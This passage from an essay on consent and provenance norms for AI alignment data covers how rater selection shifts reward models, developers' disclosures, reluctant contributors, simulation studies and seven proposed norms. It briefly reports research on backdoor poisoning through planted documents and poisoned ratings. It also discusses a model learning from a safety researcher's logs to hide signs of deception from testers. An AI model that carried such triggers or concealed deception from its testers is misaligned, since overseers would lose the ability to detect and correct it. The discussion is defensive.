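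Contributors should be able to end permission for a replica or a skill file that imitates them, after a notice period long enough for the buyer to finish work in progress. For general training, a permanent sale seems acceptable if the contributor can still keep the recording out of future models. The buyer should also tell contributors which kinds of withdrawal it can carry out. A developer with good records can keep this promise: "We will delete your recordings within 30 days, but we cannot remove their effect on models we have already trained."

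Ruth's company never told her that the permission was permanent, or that it covered AI, so the company cannot rely on the argument for permanent sales. It could delete her calls and have the supplier rewrite the playbook without the 12 that were hers, probably within a few days.

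## Consent and provenance norms for alignment data

Ruth's corrections to the new system's drafts gave it examples of good selling. If she struck out a sentence that pushed a pensioner towards a package he didn't need, she also showed the system how to treat people. *Alignment data* is human data, like that correction, that developers use to shape or test an AI system's conduct. Most of it comes from paid raters who compare answers, experts who write good answers for models to learn from, and users whose conversations the developer keeps. Safety researchers, who study how models misbehave, are a fourth source because their notes and code could train systems that automate their research.

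### What developers disclose

In the technical document released with its model Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic says it hires crowd workers through outside platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. It promises to use only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and are committed to safe working practices. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), experienced professionals helped create examples of real knowledge work to improve how OpenAI's models "assist with those tasks". In these documents, neither company mentions that the same examples might help a model replace people in those professions.

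OpenAI published its summary under the European rule on training data. Blankvoort and colleagues note that the rule is partly meant to help people exercise their rights. Such summaries became much more common during 2026, but AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave them mostly a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists "preference data" among the training material for Claude Opus 5 but gives no detail about the raters.

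Users get more detail and more choice. An earlier Anthropic policy ruled out training on people's chats except in listed cases. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, explains that the terms announced in August 2025 allow such training unless the user turns a setting off. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), existing users had to accept or decline training by 8 October to keep using Claude. If they accepted, Anthropic would keep their new chats for five years instead of 30 days. OpenAI may also train on what individuals type into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their settings and opt-outs. Maynard compared the European summaries in July 2026 and found that Meta reported training on user data, while the developers of three open models, Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3, reported none.

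The setting doesn't cover every conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company may also use conversations flagged for safety review, including to train models that detect misuse. A user who presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button may think they are rating one answer, but the button sends the whole conversation, which Anthropic can keep for up to five years.

Safety researchers hardly appear in these documents. Anthropic discloses in its European summary that it "may also incorporate data derived from Anthropic employees' use of internal-only model versions", but it doesn't say there which employees it means or whether they can refuse. OpenAI's description of GPT-5, quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), mentions data from "human trainers and researchers" without further explanation.

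Whether such data could help replace research staff is no longer a remote question. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. In its amended securities filing that November, the company said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. A company that expects such acceleration can foresee that its researchers' work may be used to automate research.

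### How ratings differ from other recordings

Ratings carry opinions about how a system should behave, so the choice of raters affects whose opinions it learns. Suppose 100 raters compare a blunt answer with a gentle one, and 70 prefer the blunt one. Under the usual formula for reward models, the blunt answer then scores $\ln(70/30) = 0.85$ higher. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the odds after the second stage of training are

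$$\frac{p_{\text{blunt}}}{p_{\text{gentle}}} = e^{\Delta r/\beta},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the gap between the scores and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With $\beta = 0.2$, the trained model gives the blunt answer about 99 per cent of the time, although 30 of the 100 raters preferred the other.

Now suppose 45 of the 70 who like bluntness object to the terms and decline to take part. The remaining raters favour the gentle answer by 30 to 25, and by the same calculation the model gives the blunt answer only 29 per cent of the time, even though nobody has changed their mind. Real training uses many questions and doesn't fit each pair this neatly, but it can likewise magnify a small change in who takes part.

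In 2025, Dalia Ali and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings of AI answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and models fine-tuned on different groups' ratings behaved differently. The experiment didn't test how much consent rules affect who agrees to rate.

The claim that hidden or coerced collection lowers quality is still mostly conjecture. The closest evidence is about shortcuts in general. Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33 to 46 per cent of crowd workers on a summarising task had used a language model to do it, but they didn't compare willing workers with unwilling ones, or informed workers with uninformed ones. Carelessness may also do less harm than one might expect. If 30 of the 100 raters clicked at random, a 70 per cent preference would show up as about 64 per cent. Random clicking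 weakens the signal but, unlike the refusals in the example, doesn't tend to reverse it.

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that planting 250 documents in training data could make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The number needed hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Ratings seem harder to corrupt. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr found in 2023 that an attacker had to alter about 5 per cent of them for a hidden trigger to survive both stages of training.

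These experiments did not test whether provenance helps to catch an attacker. It plausibly would, because an auditor who noticed a model behaving oddly around one phrase could look up who had supplied the examples containing it. But privacy measures can prevent this. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company separates chats from users' identities before using them. Unless it keeps a record linking the two, an auditor with 250 suspicious chats couldn't tell whether they came from 250 people or one.

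### Reluctant contributors

Some people supply alignment data without knowing it, or know but can't stop. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*. The paper uses the term *reluctant data contributor* for someone who would withdraw their data from AI training if they had enough information and a real chance to refuse.

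Sabrina, a volunteer moderator, knew that her online community was a source of training data. She could leave or accept the training, and she objected to anyone treating her continued work as consent. Fiona, a paid content moderator, didn't realise that her work was training an AI system. Her employer had shown her samples and told her in interviews that the job might be "slightly challenging". She then spent her time watching videos of the war in her home country.

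The interviews are useful for showing that reluctance takes different forms. Better information would have helped Fiona decide whether to take the job, while Sabrina already had the information and needed a way to stay in her community without contributing to training. The interviews can't show how common reluctance is, because they covered only twelve people, recruited partly through advocacy lists and moderators' forums.

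### Consent designed in advance

Researchers who simulate particular people have had to think about consent from the start, because imitation is their aim. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants knew that the interviewer was an AI. They then completed surveys, experiments and games played for real money, and received $60 for the interview and this first round of tasks.

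To simulate someone, the researchers gave a language model that person's interview and survey answers, except the answers it had to predict, and told it to respond as the person would. It matched people's real answers to a long-running social survey 72.8 per cent of the time. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time. A model given only facts such as age, race and political views was right 60.4 per cent of the time, barely better than always guessing the most common answer. The interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions of what people did in the games.

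A further test with 200 of the participants suggests that the richer simulations imitate individuals. The version built from demographic facts showed 75 per cent agreement with a generic simulation, which had no information about the person, and 61 per cent with the person. Adding the interview and survey answers lowered agreement with the generic simulation to 64 per cent and raised agreement with the person to 73 per cent.

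Under the terms of consent, Stanford University holds the data and researchers may use it only for academic work. Three members of the team later founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, and a fourth owns part of it. They now have a commercial reason to want the interviews, but the original terms bar the company from using them. Park and colleagues say nobody has used the interviews or the simulations commercially and nobody will.

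Their results also show a limit of partial withdrawal. When they removed a random 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy from interviews alone fell from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. When they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary, accuracy was 68.7 per cent. A participant who had the university delete most of her interview, or keep only notes of it, would therefore remain nearly as easy to imitate.

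Other studies give participants more control over which data researchers use. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), programmers choose which of their recorded chats with coding assistants the researchers may use to simulate them, and read who will see the chats and for how long. They then mark each message from "the simulated you". Participants in *ProAgentBench* (2026) let researchers record screenshots of their computer use. Software filtered out banking and medical applications and looked for personal details, and participants could then delete any screenshot without giving a reason. The researchers promised to delete everything within seven days if someone withdrew, and their licence forbids using the data commercially or to monitor anyone. Meta's keystroke programme collected similar material from its employees but gave them far less choice.

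### Seven candidate norms

The disputes over voices, writing and workplace records suggest seven norms that could govern alignment data:

1. Disclose replacement as a purpose.
2. Ask separately about recording, training and imitation.
3. Allow refusal without penalty.
4. Keep provenance.
5. State the limits of withdrawal.
6. Share the gains.
7. Seek group approval where other people stand to lose work.

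*Disclosing replacement* matters because the prospect of being replaced would affect many people's decision to contribute. Disclosure will probably lead some experts to refuse and others to charge more. A developer that hires accountants to write examples of accounting knows what those examples are for, even if it objects that a general model may eventually do thousands of jobs and that a warning would therefore be endless or too vague to be useful. The notice also has to be short. Katie, a former worker on Amazon's task marketplace, told Ajmani and colleagues that most workers there skip long consent forms because "time is money".

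A developer should ask separately about different uses of a person's data, because someone might be happy with one use and not another. Park and colleagues used their interviews to imitate the people who gave them, and also to fine-tune a second model on some participants' answers so that it could predict other participants' answers. But more questions mean more forms, and people may click through three boxes as quickly as one. The participants in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) read sixteen statements, on matters from audio recording to the reuse of their data, and then gave a single yes or no to all of them. Asking about imitation only when someone plans it would keep the forms shorter and make the question harder to miss.

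*Refusal without penalty* is easy to offer users, who can turn off training and keep using the chatbot. It is harder to offer paid raters, because rating is their job. A rater who declines a task loses only the fee for that task, provided that the platform doesn't then send her less work. Falen, a clinician who labels mental-health sessions for an AI company, can say that a session is too hard and get a different one. Allowing this means that unpleasant material takes longer to label, or that the company has to pay more for it.

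*Provenance* has the strongest safety argument of the seven, because both auditors and contributors need it. It also carries the most serious risk. A file linking named people to their judgments about abortion or a war could do great harm if it leaked, and Meta's programme showed that internal records do get exposed. Replacing names with codes reduces the danger but won't protect everybody, since the only Basque-speaking surgeon among a project's raters is easy to identify without her name.

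*Stating the limits of withdrawal* has little downside for a developer, apart from putting off some contributors. Anthropic already tells users that it won't use deleted chats in future training and that their rights over its training data "are limited". A critic could reply that such a warning lets a company excuse itself in advance, but it is much less of an excuse if the company also gives people a period in which withdrawal works completely. Participants in the preference-agent study had a month. A developer that waited a month before training on new data could honour every request it received in that time, though the data it used would be slightly older.

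*Sharing the gains* would recognise that contributors helped to make a valuable product, but it creates a problem peculiar to alignment data. A rater who earns a percentage of a chatbot's revenue has a reason to prefer answers that sell, and flattery may sell better than honesty. A fixed bonus avoids this. For users, the sums would be tiny, since $100 million divided among 100 million people is a dollar each. Park and colleagues took another fair approach by paying people for their time and ruling out commercial gains altogether. Decent pay and safe conditions seem more important for raters than a share of revenue.

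*Group approval* addresses the complaint of people who lose work because somebody else consented. It would be slow, and most raters and users have no union to give it. A developer might also ask the wrong group. Doctors have a good claim to negotiate over a system that takes their work, but the system's behavior affects patients, so doctors shouldn't settle both matters alone. A developer could bargain with the profession about jobs and recruit patients as well as doctors to rate the answers. Even so, this norm is practical only where a definite workforce is at risk and somebody can represent it.

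### Urgency, skewed samples and broad consent

People who want fewer restrictions can point out that safety work is urgent. If powerful models arrive before developers know how to control them, everyone may suffer, including the contributors the norms are meant to protect. Strict consent rules would also eliminate some safety data. For example, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon is unlikely to agree to let the developer train a detector on the conversation.

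That is a good argument for using flagged conversations without permission, as long as the exception stays narrow. A version of Anthropic's privacy policy copied by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, also let the company use flagged chats to "advance AI safety research" after a user opted out. That phrase could cover nearly anything a safety team does, whereas an outsider could check whether chats were used to detect misuse.

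Urgency is a weaker argument against disclosure. The consent page in *SWE-WhatIf* takes about two minutes, and telling a group of hired accountants what their examples are for would not noticeably delay a safety project. Much alignment data also serves a commercial purpose, because ratings that make a chatbot safer also make it more pleasant to use and easier to sell. A developer can't fairly cite the urgency of safety work for all the data it collects for commercial reasons.

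It is sometimes impossible to ask everyone for consent. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) searched 5.7 million Reddit posts from an 18-month period and found 575,000 about harms from AI, such as security breaches and grief after a company withdrew an AI companion. They accept that posting in public isn't consent to research, but went ahead with other protections. They published summaries instead of the posts and used an AI service that is guaranteed not to train on the data it receives. This seems justified, because the aim was to detect harms early and nothing in the project imitates the people who posted or does their work.

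A second argument for relaxing consent is that refusals skew the sample, as in the example of the blunt answer. A 2009 review by Michelle Kho and colleagues offers some evidence from medicine. It covered 17 studies that asked patients for permission to use their medical records, and about two-thirds of the patients agreed. Those who agreed often differed from those who didn't, but not in any consistent direction, so researchers couldn't apply a standard correction.

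Refusals can make a sample less representative, but collecting data without permission doesn't make it representative either. Rowe and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. A developer who asks permission knows whom it invited and can recruit more people from the groups that refuse. This works if the new recruits resemble the people who refused, but not if everyone with a certain opinion refuses.

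The best precedent for looser rules is *broad consent*, in which people agree to a general kind of research without knowing the specific studies. About 500,000 volunteers joined UK Biobank, a British medical database, on these terms between 2006 and 2010, under independent ethical oversight. Researchers could not have listed every disease they would study, and drug companies may use the data too. Even with broad consent, only about 5.5 per cent of those invited took part, and they were healthier than average, so the sample was still unrepresentative.

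Broad consent would suit much alignment data. Someone could reasonably agree to rate answers "for research on making AI systems safe" without approving each experiment. But the medical volunteers relied on oversight by people outside the project, and an AI company's own privacy team is not a substitute for that. Giving blood also doesn't usually put a volunteer's job at risk, as contributing training data can. Broad consent should therefore not extend to imitating contributors or automating their work. A developer can name these uses in advance and ought to ask about them specifically.

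### Three datasets

The norms ask for different things depending on who supplied the data.

| Norm | Ratings by paid workers | Users' conversations | A safety researcher's work logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose replacement | Yes, when experts rate work in their own field | A general notice is usually enough | Yes, before logging starts |
| Ask separately | Training is the job, so ask again only about imitation | Yes, about training | Yes, about recording, training and imitation |
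| Refusal without penalty | Let raters skip tasks | Yes, except for flagged misuse | Yes, but hard to guarantee |
| Keep provenance | Codes, with raters' backgrounds | Codes, kept for a limited time | Detailed, including which models used the logs |
| Limits of withdrawal | A fixed period before training | Deletion before future training | A fixed period, and an end to any imitation |
| Share the gains | A fixed bonus at most | Impractical | Protection if the job goes |
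| Group approval | Where a profession is at risk | No | From the research staff |

The middle column assumes an ordinary user. A freelance programmer who spends every working day in Codex hands over a detailed record of how she does her job, so she has much more reason to want the warning about replacement than someone asking for recipes. Developers could give this warning when people sign up for a professional tool.

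Who takes part matters most for ratings, because a few thousand raters may influence how a system treats hundreds of millions of people. Recording raters' backgrounds helps an auditor notice when a group is missing, but also makes individual raters easier to identify. Privacy is the main concern with users' conversations, so it makes sense to keep less information about each person and delete it sooner.

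Work logs are the hardest case. Suppose a safety researcher called Nadia spends a year trying to catch a model deceiving its testers. Her employer has a log of every experiment, including the hundreds that failed, and wants to use the logs to train a system that can do such research by itself. The company would need consent from Nadia and from the colleagues whose messages appear in the logs. The screening and deletion rights in *ProAgentBench* would suit her, but those participants were volunteers. Because Nadia has a manager, someone else should ask for her consent.

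Nadia may well say yes. She might think automated safety research is badly needed and be glad to hand over part of her job, whereas Ruth had no comparable reason to. She might instead worry that the company would use the same logs to build more capable models faster. She could agree on condition that the logs train only systems for safety research, much as Stanford's participants agreed only to academic use. The company would find that condition hard to keep, because a system that is good at finding flaws in a model can also help build the next one.

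Nadia's permission also can't settle whether the company should use her logs to train the model she is testing. The logs describe which signs of deception she looks for, so a model trained on them might get better at hiding those signs. The people who rely on her tests would bear that risk without having agreed to it. The company should keep the logs away from that model even if Nadia consents, and an outside auditor would need a provenance record to check that it did.
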